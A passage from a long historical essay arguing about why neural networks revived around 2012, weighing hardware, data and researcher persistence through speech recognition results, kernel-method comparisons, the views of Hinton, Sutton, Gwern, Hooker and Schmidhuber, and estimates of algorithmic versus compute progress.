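Malik was in the audience when Krizhevsky presented the results in Florence in October 2012. People were impressed but asked whether other groups could reproduce them and whether the method could also find objects within a photograph. Within a year or two, it was clear that both were possible. Malik credits the technical innovations, but also gives "big data" and "big computation" a lot of the credit. He says that the "true believers" had put much of their effort into learning without labels, with little success on the problems the field cared about.

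The review *Academic competitions* (2023) calls the ImageNet contest a catalyst and test bed for deep learning, but says it did not itself bring about the new techniques. A good test mostly changes how soon people believe a result, and this one may have brought acceptance forward by several years. DanNet had used much the same approach in 2011 without persuading most vision researchers.

### Speech recognition

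Neural networks were also winning in speech recognition, where ImageNet played no part and the first results came three years before AlexNet.

A typical speech recogniser of the 2000s had two main parts. A hidden Markov model represented which sounds tend to follow which, and a Gaussian mixture model scored how well each frame, a slice of sound a few hundredths of a second long, fitted each possible sound. The new systems kept the hidden Markov model but replaced the mixture model with a neural network, which took in several neighbouring frames and gave a probability for each sound.

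Researchers had tried neural networks with a single hidden layer for speech recognition around 1990. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, write that neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms of that time were good enough to train networks with many hidden layers on large amounts of data. The gains from one hidden layer were too small to displace the older method, Gaussian mixture models.

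Hinton's students Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl tried again with up to eight hidden layers, pre-training and GPUs. In December 2009 they presented results on TIMIT, a small set of recorded sentences, at a workshop that Hinton had organised with Li Deng and Dong Yu of Microsoft. Their network got about 23 per cent of the speech sounds wrong, compared with about 25 per cent for the best previous single system, which was Deng's. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury call the improvement slight in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (2013). But Microsoft's researchers found that the two systems made very different kinds of mistakes, and took this as a reason to study the network further.

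Three companies then tried the method on five harder tasks. Each figure in this table is the percentage of words the system got wrong, except for Bing, where it is the percentage of sentences.

| Task | Company | Hours of training speech | Older method | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, telephone conversations | Microsoft | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| Bing voice search | Microsoft | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 |
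| Broadcast news | IBM | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| YouTube videos | Google | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 |
| Google voice input | Google | 5,870 | 16.0, with more data | 12.3 |

On Switchboard, the older method needed about 2,000 hours of speech to reach a word error rate of 18.6 per cent, and the neural network matched it with less than a sixth as much data. The gain on broadcast news was much smaller.

These tasks help separate the effects of data and computing. Texas Instruments recorded the original Switchboard calls in 1990 and 1991, and TIMIT is older, so a shortage of data can't explain why the improvement in speech recognition came around 2010 and not ten years earlier. Computing is the more likely reason. Deng and colleagues say training was so slow, "even on GPUs", that they could not run the experiments needed to find out which parts of their recipe mattered.

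Pre-training turned out to be unnecessary when there was plenty of labelled speech. Its main effect then was to give the starting weights roughly the right size, and there were simpler ways to do that. Speech researchers had long divided each sound into many versions, depending on the sounds before and after it, and networks did much better when they had a separate output for each version. People who knew only about neural networks would probably have missed this.

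The method reached the companies largely through Hinton's students. Dahl worked with Deng and Yu at Microsoft, Mohamed worked with IBM's speech group, and Navdeep Jaitly took the method to Google as an intern. The companies could test the method themselves by replacing one component and leaving most of the recogniser unchanged. By 2012 researchers from all three companies were writing a joint review with the Toronto group.

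The patience explanation predicts this pattern, in which the successes trace back to one laboratory. The companies also needed little time once they had a result they could check. Microsoft cut errors on Switchboard by a third less than two years after the workshop. A company with that much speech data, money and expertise might soon have found the method on its own, but in 2009 none of the three had.

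### Kernel methods on the same GPUs

Neural networks beat Gaussian mixtures in speech recognition and hand-designed features in vision. If the lottery claim is right, a rival method given the same hardware and care should have done about as well. Two groups, at the University of Southern California and Columbia, tested something close to this with Brian Kingsbury and Michael Picheny of IBM. Kingsbury had also helped write the 2012 review of neural networks, so he was unlikely to be biased towards kernel methods.

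The obstacle was the number of pairs to compare, since 20 hours of speech contained 7.7 million frames, or about 30 trillion pairs. Lu, May and colleagues (2014), in *How to Scale Up Kernel Methods*, avoided this with a trick that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht had published in 2007. It replaces each example *x* with *D* numbers, called random features:

φᵢ(x) = √(2/D) cos(ωᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is a list of random numbers, one for each input, and bᵢ is a random shift. Each feature is the height of a randomly chosen wave at the point *x*. Two examples that are close together have similar heights on most waves, and two that are far apart don't. Multiplying the heights and adding up the products therefore gives roughly the likeness score that the kernel would have given:

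K(x, z) ≈ φ₁(x)φ₁(z) + φ₂(x)φ₂(z) + … + φ_D(x)φ_D(z)

The computer can then train an ordinary linear classifier on the features without comparing pairs of examples. The training time grows in proportion to the number of examples, as it does for a neural network, and the problem still has a single best solution.

This is in effect a neural network with one very wide hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed. It consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, so it suits a GPU about as well as an ordinary network does, which makes it a fairer test of the lottery claim than the older GPU versions of support vector machines.

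| Task | Best kernel model, error | Best neural network, error |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, with distorted copies | 0.85% | 0.69% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 42.2% | 43.3% |
| Bengali speech | 70.0% | 69.5% |
| Cantonese speech | 65.7% | 66.3% |

The speech figures are percentages of words for Bengali and of characters for Cantonese. They are high because each system had only 20 hours of speech to learn from, and the team held back a tenth of that for tuning. The kernel models also beat IBM's own neural network on both languages, by 0.4 points on Bengali and 1.6 on Cantonese.

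Lu and colleagues say that kernel models and neural networks took about the same time to train. On one GPU, a kernel model with 25,000 features needed up to 20 passes of 15 minutes each, or five hours. A network with four hidden layers needed 12 hours of pre-training, then about ten passes of 28 minutes each, or about five hours. But the best kernel models for speech had 150,000 to 200,000 features, which the team could train in separate blocks of 25,000. Training six to eight blocks on one GPU would have taken 30 to 40 hours, about twice as long as training the network, including its pre-training.

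The comparison changes again when tuning is included. A kernel model has two or three settings to choose, while a neural network has many more, including the number and size of its layers. Lu and colleagues say that people commonly train hundreds or thousands of networks and pick the best. Over a whole project, kernel methods could easily have needed less computation.

For plain networks and small amounts of speech, these results are good evidence for the lottery claim. A later paper, *Kernel Approximation Methods for Speech Recognition* (2017), extends them to four speech datasets, including TIMIT and broadcast news. Kernel methods again performed about as well as deep networks, but only after the team added three techniques, including one that keeps the most useful random features and discards the rest.

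In vision, however, nothing in these experiments suggests that kernel methods with random features could have won the ImageNet contest, as a convolutional network had. Lu and colleagues left out convolutional networks because these have built-in knowledge about images, which their kernel models lacked. That is reasonable when comparing two general methods of learning, but it excluded networks such as DanNet, which in 2011 had got 19.5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs wrong, less than half the error of either method in the table.

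Twenty hours of speech is also far less than the 309 hours of Switchboard or the 5,870 of Google's voice input. The threshold claim is about what happens as data and computing grow, so a tie on small datasets is weak evidence against it. Neural networks for speech were also still improving. By 2013, according to Deng and colleagues, convolutional layers had made them considerably better, and recurrent networks with several layers had beaten every other method on TIMIT. The kernel models of 2014 had caught up with the plain networks of a few years earlier.

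Hardware alone does not easily explain the timing. Rahimi and Recht published their random features method in 2007, a year after Nvidia announced CUDA. Somebody could have combined the two and applied them to speech by 2009, when Mohamed and Dahl presented their network. Yet Lu and colleagues believed in 2014 that theirs was the first direct comparison of kernel methods and neural networks on large problems. Kernel researchers had the same access to the hardware as Hinton's students. Kernel methods seem to have lacked a group that wanted to spend several years making them work at that scale.

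## 2012 to 2026: how researchers have argued for and against the hardware explanation

Once neural networks had succeeded, the debate shifted from whether they worked to why success had taken so long. Hinton changed his mind about the reason.

### What Hinton thought had gone wrong

Hinton, in *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, an undated summary of a talk, gave two reasons why people had abandoned networks with many layers. It was hard to get enough labelled data, and it was hard to find good weights. He recommended pre-training as the cure for both and did not mention slow computers. In a course lecture from 2012, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, he said that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. By January 2015, in the slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, both numbers had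 grown, and he gave four reasons why backpropagation had disappointed people after 1986:

1. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
2. The computers were millions of times too slow.
3. Researchers started training from badly chosen weights.
4. They used the wrong non-linearity, which is the function a neuron applies to its sum.

AlexNet needed about six million times as much arithmetic as the zip-code network of 1989 and used 165 times as many labelled images. Hinton's figure for computing is therefore about right. His figure for data is too high if the comparison is with the zip-code network, but he may have been thinking of the even smaller toy problems of 1986.

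The mistake about starting weights is easy to make. Suppose each layer has 1,000 neurons and the starting weights are random positive or negative numbers of typical size *s*. Backpropagation finds the error signal at a neuron by adding up 1,000 signals from the layer above, each multiplied by a weight. Most of the sum cancels because the signs are random, so the result is about √1,000 × *s*, or 32*s*, times as large as the signals above. If *s* is 0.01, the signal shrinks to about a third at every layer, and only 0.3 per cent is left after five layers. If *s* is 0.03, the signal stays roughly the same size.

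Choosing a better *s* takes no extra computing, and better non-linearities already existed. LeCun used one with a steeper slope in the 1990s, and Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) dates rectified linear units to 1969. But researchers had many such tricks and could tell which ones mattered only by training a lot of networks, so the shortage of computing probably explains why they kept using a poor *s* and poor non-linearities for so long.

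In an interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, transcribed by VoiceTube, Hinton said that he had long blamed the algorithms and the use of labels, but that it turned out to be "mainly a question of scale". This is good evidence for the hardware explanation, since few people had more to lose by saying it. It also counts against the patience explanation, because the persistent researchers had spent much of the 2000s working on the wrong problem, learning without labels.

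The 2015 slides also credit Jeff Dean of Google, who decided that neural networks might do amazing things with enough computation and built the systems to try it. Dean had written about training networks on parallel computers in 1990, then left the field, made his name in other work, and came back once computers were powerful enough.

In his 2012 lecture, Hinton showed a 1995 bet between Larry Jackel of Bell Labs and Vladimir Vapnik, who had published the learning-curve method together two years earlier. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why large neural networks worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Both were wrong, and in Hinton's view both had missed that the networks were held back by practical limits on computing and data.

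### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, turned the hardware explanation into a general rule for artificial intelligence. He argues that researchers plan as if they will always have the computing power they have now. If that were true, the best way to improve a program would be to build in what people know about the problem, and this does work for a while. But computing gets cheaper, and programs full of human knowledge make poor use of the extra power. Simpler programs eventually outperform them by searching through more possibilities or learning from more examples.

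Rich Sutton's examples in "The Bitter Lesson" are chess, Go, speech and vision. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of the game. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, hidden Markov models beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Deep networks later did better with less built-in knowledge and more computing. Gwern, in *2019 News*, called the essay the year's most discussed editorial on deep learning.

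Sutton says that the extra computing arrives in "a slightly longer time than a typical research project", but for neural networks the wait was far longer. Schmidhuber estimates that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, and at that rate a six-million-fold increase takes 34 years. GPUs helped to cut the wait to 23 years, which is still most of a career. A researcher who accepted Sutton's argument in 1989 would have had good reason to work on something else until about 2005.

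Sutton's rule also doesn't single out neural networks. Kernel methods learn from examples too, and a kernel with random features contains less human knowledge than a convolutional network, whose design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related. That assumption had mattered a great deal to the zip-code network. Sutton allows for it, saying that modern vision networks keep "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". So the right amount of built-in knowledge is small but not zero, and his rule gives no way to tell in advance how small.

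### Why nobody saw it coming

In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, Gwern asks why he and almost everyone else had been wrong to ignore neural networks. He argues that while computing and data are scarce, researchers get better results by building in knowledge, so general methods, which have to learn everything, look worst. Those methods then attract little money and few people, so they go on looking bad. Computing keeps getting cheaper, but nobody takes forecasts based on that trend seriously. The cycle ends only when a single GPU is enough for somebody with almost no funding to keep failing until something works.

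He wonders which graph he should have believed, but can't remember seeing one. Bell Labs researchers had drawn such graphs in 1993, when they extended learning curves to predict which network would perform best. But their horizontal axis showed the number of training examples, not the amount of computing, and few people seem to have taken the idea further.

Gwern concedes that researchers with the right techniques could have given an impressive demonstration on a supercomputer years earlier, but they could not have found those techniques without first running many failed prototypes on the same supercomputer. Training AlexNet, for example, took about 400 million billion operations. A machine doing a trillion operations per second would have needed less than five days at full speed, and the fastest supercomputers reached that speed in the late 1990s. They would have run well below it in practice,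 and nobody had a million labelled photographs. Still, enough computing power for one successful run existed about 15 years before AlexNet, but no neural network researcher could have had such a machine for all the unsuccessful runs.

He concludes from this that neural networks could not have succeeded earlier. He says that introducing convolution in the 1970s would have sped up progress only a little, and that introducing backpropagation in the 1950s would hardly have mattered. He adds that researchers did introduce residual networks in the 1980s, to no effect.

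The work at Bell Labs is a problem for this account. If general methods look worst when computing is scarce, neural networks should have looked bad in 1989, but LeCun's zip-code reader was competitive with other methods, and banks later relied on his networks. According to *The ups and downs of back propagation*, backpropagation was also in wide use for detecting credit card fraud, even as machine-learning researchers were giving up on it.

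Gwern could reply that LeCun succeeded because he had built knowledge into the network himself, in the form of convolution. He could add that the success didn't spread, citing Understanding AI's report that LeCun and others did badly with larger and more complex images. Both replies are fair, but the researchers of 1989 still had results to show a funder, and Karpathy's rebuilt network suggests that better techniques alone could have removed more than half of its errors. Small problems left room for steady progress that would have kept people interested.

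The conclusion also applies on the scale of decades. Neural networks could not have succeeded in the 1970s, and almost certainly could not have in 1990. But by 2006, plain backpropagation on an ordinary computer could have beaten the deep belief network. Gwern's trap explains why nobody seems to have tried this, but does not show that it was impossible. A few well-placed people could still have changed the date of the revival by several years.

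### Hooker's lottery

Sutton and Gwern both assume that the better method won. Hooker questions that assumption, and her main example is what she calls the lost decades. She dates backpropagation to 1963, convolutional networks to 1982 and the combination of the two to 1989, and says that most researchers accepted deep networks only three decades later. She argues that an idea fails if even one of the things it needs is missing.

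Hooker compares this with Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable computer in 1837 but couldn't get its parts made precisely enough. Nobody carried on his work after he died in 1871, and other people rediscovered the main concepts about a century later, when they had the tools to show that the idea worked. Hooker uses the story to illustrate the role of hardware, but it also counts against the patience explanation, because the idea came back even though no researchers had persisted with it.

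Hooker believes that software can also determine which research ideas succeed. Until the mid-1990s, AI students had to learn LISP or PROLOG, and neural networks were cumbersome to write in either language. She says that no language was clearly suited to networks until Matlab appeared in 1992, and that it is hard to separate the long popularity of rule-based AI from its fit with the languages and machines of the time. But the available software may have been mostly a result of which approach researchers favored. John McCarthy designed LISP with rule-based AI in mind, and researchers at Bell Labs who wanted software for neural networks wrote their own in the 1980s.

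The lost decades are better evidence for the threshold claim than for the lottery claim. In Hooker's example, unsuitable hardware holds back a promising idea for decades, and the idea succeeds once the hardware improves. If any methods won the lottery, it was those that did well on ordinary processors in the meantime.

It also matters whether the old machines were unsuitable or just slow. Each of AlexNet's two GPUs performed about 200 billion multiply-adds per second, or 1.7 million times as many as the SUN workstation of 1989. Researchers who moved convolutional networks or plain backpropagation to GPUs in 2009 and 2010 reported gains of roughly 40 to 150 times over an ordinary processor. Dividing the first number by the second gives:

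1.7 million ÷ 150 ≈ 11,000

1.7 million ÷ 40 ≈ 43,000

Hardware suited to neural networks contributed a factor of about a hundred, compared with more than ten thousand from progress that ordinary processors shared. Most of the decades-long delay was therefore spent waiting for faster chips of any kind.

The capsule network, which Hinton and two colleagues proposed in 2017, fits the lottery claim better. Convolutional networks are poor at recognising rotated objects and tracking how parts fit together. Capsule networks are meant to fix this with groups of neurons that jointly determine where to send their results. Hooker cites a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who found that these operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and other chips designed around matrix multiplication. So even Hinton, the most famous of the persistent researchers, had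 trouble with an idea that didn't suit the machines. But nobody knows whether capsule networks would be better on hardware that suited them, and Hooker doesn't claim to know.

Sara Hooker's argument in "The Hardware Lottery" is strongest for the period after 2012. A new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and chipmakers recover that expense only if people use the chip for more than three years. They therefore design for methods that are already popular, which makes those methods cheaper to use and even more popular. Neural networks may not have needed luck to succeed, but any successor would now have to overcome their advantage in hardware.

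Hooker also doubted in 2020 that making networks ever larger was sustainable. She pointed out that nearly doubling the number of weights in one family of image networks had raised its ImageNet accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Developers have kept increasing the scale since then. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold per year, and this growth is among the main drivers of progress. This favours the threshold claim but doesn't settle it, because nobody has spent comparable sums on a rival approach.

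Another objection to the lottery claim is based on a comparison with the brain. A brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, stores its memories where it does its processing, and has sparse connections, while a GPU draws hundreds of watts, fetches numbers from separate memory, and works best when multiplying large, dense matrices. Yet learning in both seems to depend on a huge network, a flexible structure and a great deal of experience, and comparisons of the two sometimes reveal similar internal patterns. If the same general approach suits such different hardware, the hardware probably doesn't explain why that approach prevailed. On this view, GPUs determined details such as how densely to connect the neurons, but the approach would have prevailed on other machines too.

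Hooker draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the brain, which she takes as a sign that deep networks may not be the only way. The brain has 85 billion neurons, uses about as much energy as an electric shaver, and learns from far fewer labelled examples than a deep network. It also adjusts its connections locally, without passing an error signal back through the whole network.

The two sides partly disagree because they use "neural network" to mean different things. If a brain counts as one, the hardware lottery can only have affected which kind of neural network succeeded. If the term means dense layers trained with backpropagation, GPUs may well have affected whether neural networks succeeded at all. The brain argument is relevant to the revival, since the alternatives to neural networks in 2012 were hand-designed features and kernels. But it is weak evidence, because the inventors of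 artificial neurons took their inspiration from the brain, so some resemblance was guaranteed.

### Schmidhuber's history and Lee's three bets

Schmidhuber persisted with neural networks as long as almost anyone, yet he favors the hardware explanation. In a section of *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* titled "It's the Hardware, Stupid!", he argues that the recent successes use methods from the last century and would have been impossible without faster computers. In Ukraine, Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa were already training networks with several layers in 1965, and by 1971 they had one with eight. In 1967 Shun-Ichi Amari proposed training all the layers together, at a time when computing cost billions of times more than it does today.

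Schmidhuber gives another example from his own group's work on long short-term memory (LSTM), the type of recurrent network that won the handwriting contests of 2009. In 2001 the group showed that an LSTM could learn languages that hidden Markov models could not, and by 2016 Google Translate ran on a pair of LSTMs. He says computing had to get a thousand times cheaper in between, which matches his rule that its cost falls tenfold every five years. The same rule gives a factor of about 40,000 between 1989 and 2012. That is close to the top of the range calculated above for ordinary processors, though the rule measures operations per dollar, not per chip.

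Hinton's testimony for the hardware explanation deserves more weight than Schmidhuber's, because Schmidhuber would gain credit if that explanation were true. If only computing power was missing after the early 1990s, the credit for deep learning belongs to the people who had the ideas by then, and Schmidhuber argues at length that many of them worked in his laboratory. He acknowledges that this may look like a conflict of interest but says he considers it his duty to write the history.

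In Understanding AI, Timothy Lee agrees that computing and data were essential but favours stubbornness as the explanation. He says the boom needed three people (Hinton, Li and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia) who each made an unorthodox bet and ignored widespread criticism. Huang's bet was by far the most expensive. Nvidia spent billions on CUDA, and by the end of 2008 its share price had fallen by 70 per cent. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years, and board members worried about a hostile takeover. Huang hoped to attract customers in fields such as weather simulation and oil exploration, and wasn't specifically thinking about neural networks.

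Lee's account is a useful correction to arguments like Sutton's, in which computing seems to get cheaper by itself. A chip company had to decide to make GPUs programmable and keep paying for the work while its shares fell. The hardware explanation therefore depends partly on patience, though it was the patience of a profitable business rather than a research funder.

The three bets were not equally necessary, though. Teams in Seoul and at Microsoft ran neural networks on graphics cards before CUDA existed, and speech recognition improved without ImageNet. A bigger problem is that Lee picked his three people knowing they had succeeded. Many other researchers and companies have persisted with unpopular ideas that never worked, and hardly anyone writes their histories. We would have to count those cases too to know how often stubbornness leads to success. One reader of Understanding AI commented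 that the conventional wisdom had been right, because the separate components didn't work until somebody combined them.

### Separating better algorithms from more computing

None of these writers measured how much of the progress came from better ideas rather than more computing. Other researchers have tried to, mostly for the years since AlexNet. They usually fix a level of performance and estimate how much computing a newer method needs to reach it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing required to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites another, that the computing needed for a given performance on ImageNet halves every nine months. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that halving time is 4 to 25 months. Over seven years,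 this implies an improvement of between tenfold and two-million-fold, a range that includes the 44-fold estimate.

For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared hundreds of published systems and estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They define the gain from a new method as a function *f*(*C*), where *C* is an amount of computing:

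new method with C/f(C) operations = old method with C operations

If *f*(*C*) is 10, the new method gets the same result with a tenth of the computing. Most earlier work treated this gain as a single number, but Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with *C* because some inventions might help large projects more than small ones.

The researchers took a small transformer and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, such as the function each neuron computes or the procedure for adjusting the weights. Most of the modern components reduced the computing needed by less than half. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, gave a factor of 21.7, but the measured gain from all the changes together was only 7.9. Even with generous estimates for inventions they hadn't tested, the total stayed below 100, far short of the estimated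 22,000-fold gain.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the largest with 29 million weights. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and in both families it fell along a curve of the form:

loss = 1.9 + k/C^a

The 1.9 is the part that no amount of computing removes, and *a* describes how quickly the rest falls. The transformers had a larger *a*, so their advantage grew with scale. To reach a fairly poor loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer, and to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. When the team extended the curves to the budgets of 2017, the factor was about 77. At the budgets of 2023, they attribute the gains to three sources:

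| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| A better balance between the size of the network and the amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88 per cent of the total, measured logarithmically. Someone with a small budget would have gained far less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10 million billion operations, the total gain from algorithms was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years under Moore's law.

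This closely resembles the threshold claim, but it compares two kinds of neural network instead of networks and kernels. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that the transformer's advantage grows roughly with the cube root of the computing used, so a thousand times more computing makes the advantage about ten times as large. Extending the curves to smaller amounts of computing is risky, but they would meet at around 15 trillion operations, which would have taken the SUN workstation of 1989 about two years. The researchers conclude that an important invention can be missed if it is tested only at small scale.

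The result also bears on the lottery claim, because the team counted operations rather than hours, so transformers won without getting credit for suiting GPUs. But the team admits that few people have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, while researchers spent years working this out for transformers. Some of the gap may reflect that extra effort, and methods that suit the available hardware tend to attract more research.

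The numbers are less certain than the general pattern. The compute budgets of 2023 are thousands of times larger than those in the experiments, so a small change in the slope of the LSTM curve makes a large difference to the extrapolated result. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quotes a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure, apparently from an earlier version of the same study. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also disagrees about the pattern. It allowed the slopes of the curves to change over time and found a negligible effect. However, it fitted a model to published systems that differed in many ways, whereas Gundlach and colleagues changed one thing at a time, which is usually a better way to find a cause.

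*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and illustrates it with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here *C* is the capability of a system, *A* the quality of its algorithms and *T* the computing used to train it. If *A* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100. If only *A* rises to 100, capability stays at 100. If both rise to 100, capability is 10,000.

The same paper also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because they were working at large scale. If so, the advantage partly reflects what people were looking for. Researchers in the 1990s had small computers and would have looked for methods that did well on them, which fits the success of kernel methods. The threshold would then depend on both the methods and where researchers had put their effort.

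Forecasters often treat growth in computing and progress in algorithms as independent and multiply the two rates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, starts from fourfold annual growth, approximately, in computing for the largest training runs and cites an estimate of sixfold for algorithms. It settles on a cautious combined figure of tenfold, which includes better chips, more investment and better algorithms. For algorithms alone, *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold per year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives three- to sixtyfold. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the two rates aren't independent, and much of the gain from algorithms would disappear without growth in computing.

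These measurements all begin in 2012 or later, when the revival was well under way, and nearly all of them compare neural networks with other neural networks. They make it more plausible that a method can look ordinary on small computers and pull far ahead on large ones. They can't show how much of the progress between 1989 and 2012 came from better ideas. Nobody has measured how the gap between neural networks and kernel methods changed as computing power grew over those years.

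## What would probably have happened without the persistent researchers

People who ask whether the persistent researchers were necessary are usually asking about several scenarios at once. In one, CIFAR turns down Hinton's proposal in 2004, and he and his colleagues carry on with their other grants. In another, his group in Toronto, Bengio's in Montreal and LeCun's in New York give up neural networks that year, leaving the work to Lugano, Bonn, Microsoft and a few others. In a third, everybody gives up by about 1995.

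| What is missing | Likely delay to the revival |
|---|---|
| The CIFAR programme, with the same people on other money | 0 to 1 year |
| The Toronto, Montreal and New York groups, from 2004 | 1 to 5 years |
| Everybody working on neural networks, from about 1995 | 5 to 15 years |

These ranges are judgements, not measurements. Somebody who weighed the same evidence differently could reasonably halve or double the last two.

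### AlexNet on older machines

The revival in computer vision could not have come before somebody could afford to train a network like AlexNet, however many people had believed in neural networks. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates the computing for that training run in two ways. The first counts the arithmetic as in the earlier estimate of 200 million billion multiply-adds, but starts from 750 million per photograph instead of 630 million. Counting each multiply-add as two operations, OpenAI puts the total at about 470 million billion operations. The second uses the speed of the hardware and the training time. Two cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations per second, ran for five and a half days, and OpenAI assumes that they reached a third of that speed. This gives 500 million billion operations, the figure used below.

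The SUN workstation of 1989 performed about 248,000 operations per second on the zip-code network. For 2009, the timings by Raina's team at Stanford imply about 14 billion for a dual-core processor with tuned routines and 230 billion for a gaming card. The speeds for 2000 and 2007 in this table assume steady growth between the 1989 and 2009 processors, doubling every 15 months. The memory sizes are rough but typical.

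| Year | Machine | Operations per second | Memory | Time to train AlexNet once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Workstation | 248,000 | Tens of megabytes | 64,000 years |
| 2000 | Home computer | 100 million | 128 megabytes | 155 years |
| 2007 | Home computer | 4.7 billion | 1 to 2 gigabytes | 3.4 years |
| 2009 | One gaming card | 230 billion | 1 gigabyte | 25 days |
| 2012 | Two gaming cards | 1 trillion | 6 gigabytes | 5.5 days |

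For 2007, for example:

500 million billion ÷ 4.7 billion per second ≈ 106 million seconds, or 3.4 years

The estimates for 2000 and 2007 could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but even then a run started in 2000 would have taken at least 50 years.

Memory was also a problem. AlexNet has 61 million weights of four bytes each. Training requires storing each weight, the latest calculation of how it should change, and a running average of its recent changes, which takes about 730 megabytes. The network processed 128 photographs at a time, and storing an output and an error signal for each of its 650,000 neurons for every photograph takes another 670 megabytes. The total is 1.4 gigabytes before any working space, and in practice the network did not fit on one 3-gigabyte card. Smaller batches would have reduced the memory needed for outputs and error signals, but not for the weights and their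 changes. A home computer of 2000 would therefore have had to keep fetching weights from its hard disk, and the 2009 card could have held the network only with small batches. The training photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels, take up about 240 gigabytes uncompressed, many times the capacity of a typical home disk in 2000.

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), an account by a historian at the Computer History Museum. A gaming card from that year would have needed perhaps two or three months to train AlexNet, but the training photographs were not available until Li's team finished ImageNet in 2009. So for anyone who wanted to train AlexNet just once, the data arrived last, though only shortly after the hardware. In a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues call ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient".

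Nobody could have got AlexNet right in one run. Hsu reports that Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom. At five and a half days per run, he had time for about 66 full runs. On the 2009 card he would have had time for 15. For somebody who still had to find the right settings, computing power was probably the limiting factor until about 2011.

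More money could have brought that date forward a little. Epoch AI calculates in *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* that 16 million cards of the kind used for AlexNet could have finished a training run 200 million times as large in three months. At $300 each, the cards alone would have cost about $5 billion. Nobody would have spent that much in 2012, but a dozen cards in 2010 would have cost only a few thousand dollars. The people most likely to buy them already believed in neural networks.

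Even so, neural network researchers do not seem to have bought unusual amounts of computing before 2012. OpenAI finds that the computing used for well-known results doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, and that the field's booms and slumps had little effect on this rate. After 2012, the success of neural networks brought them more computing than the earlier trend, and the amount used doubled every 3.4 months.

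In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy cannot think of any one thing that could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years. He gives most of the credit to the engineers who built better chips, larger hard drives, image search and Mechanical Turk, and credits AlexNet's authors with the "final assembly". The arithmetic supports him, since on the same assumptions a run in 2002 would have taken about 50 years. But the case for persistence depends on how much later AlexNet might have come without the persistent researchers, not on how much sooner it could have come. One reader replied that James Watt's steam engine leaked until John Wilkinson's method of boring cannon gave it a cylinder that fitted. The lack of such a method had held Watt back, but the method was useful to him only because he already had an engine to put the cylinder in.

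### Without the CIFAR programme

If CIFAR had refused to fund Hinton in 2004, Krizhevsky and Sutskever would very likely still have been his students. Hinton had other grants, and neither ImageNet nor Nvidia's chips depended on CIFAR. The GPU program that became AlexNet, cuda-convnet, first ran on CIFAR-10, but Krizhevsky could have developed it on another set of small images.

DanNet makes a long delay even less likely, because it shows that there was more than one persistent group and that no single funder was indispensable. The team in Lugano had a fast convolutional network on GPUs by early 2011 and no money from CIFAR. Schmidhuber (2021), in the essay *2011*, traces many of the basic ideas behind his group's later work to 1990 and 1991, so he had been working on them for about twenty years when DanNet started winning. It is therefore a mistake to treat DanNet as evidence that persistence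 was unnecessary, as some people do.

Without CIFAR's programme, the revival might still have come a few months later. The programme introduced people to one another, and some students may have entered the field because of a summer school. One of those introductions or students may have saved somebody a few months in 2006 or 2009. The delay would have been several years only if CIFAR had supplied something that its members could not get elsewhere, and nothing in their grants or acknowledgements suggests that it did.

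### Without Toronto, Montreal and New York

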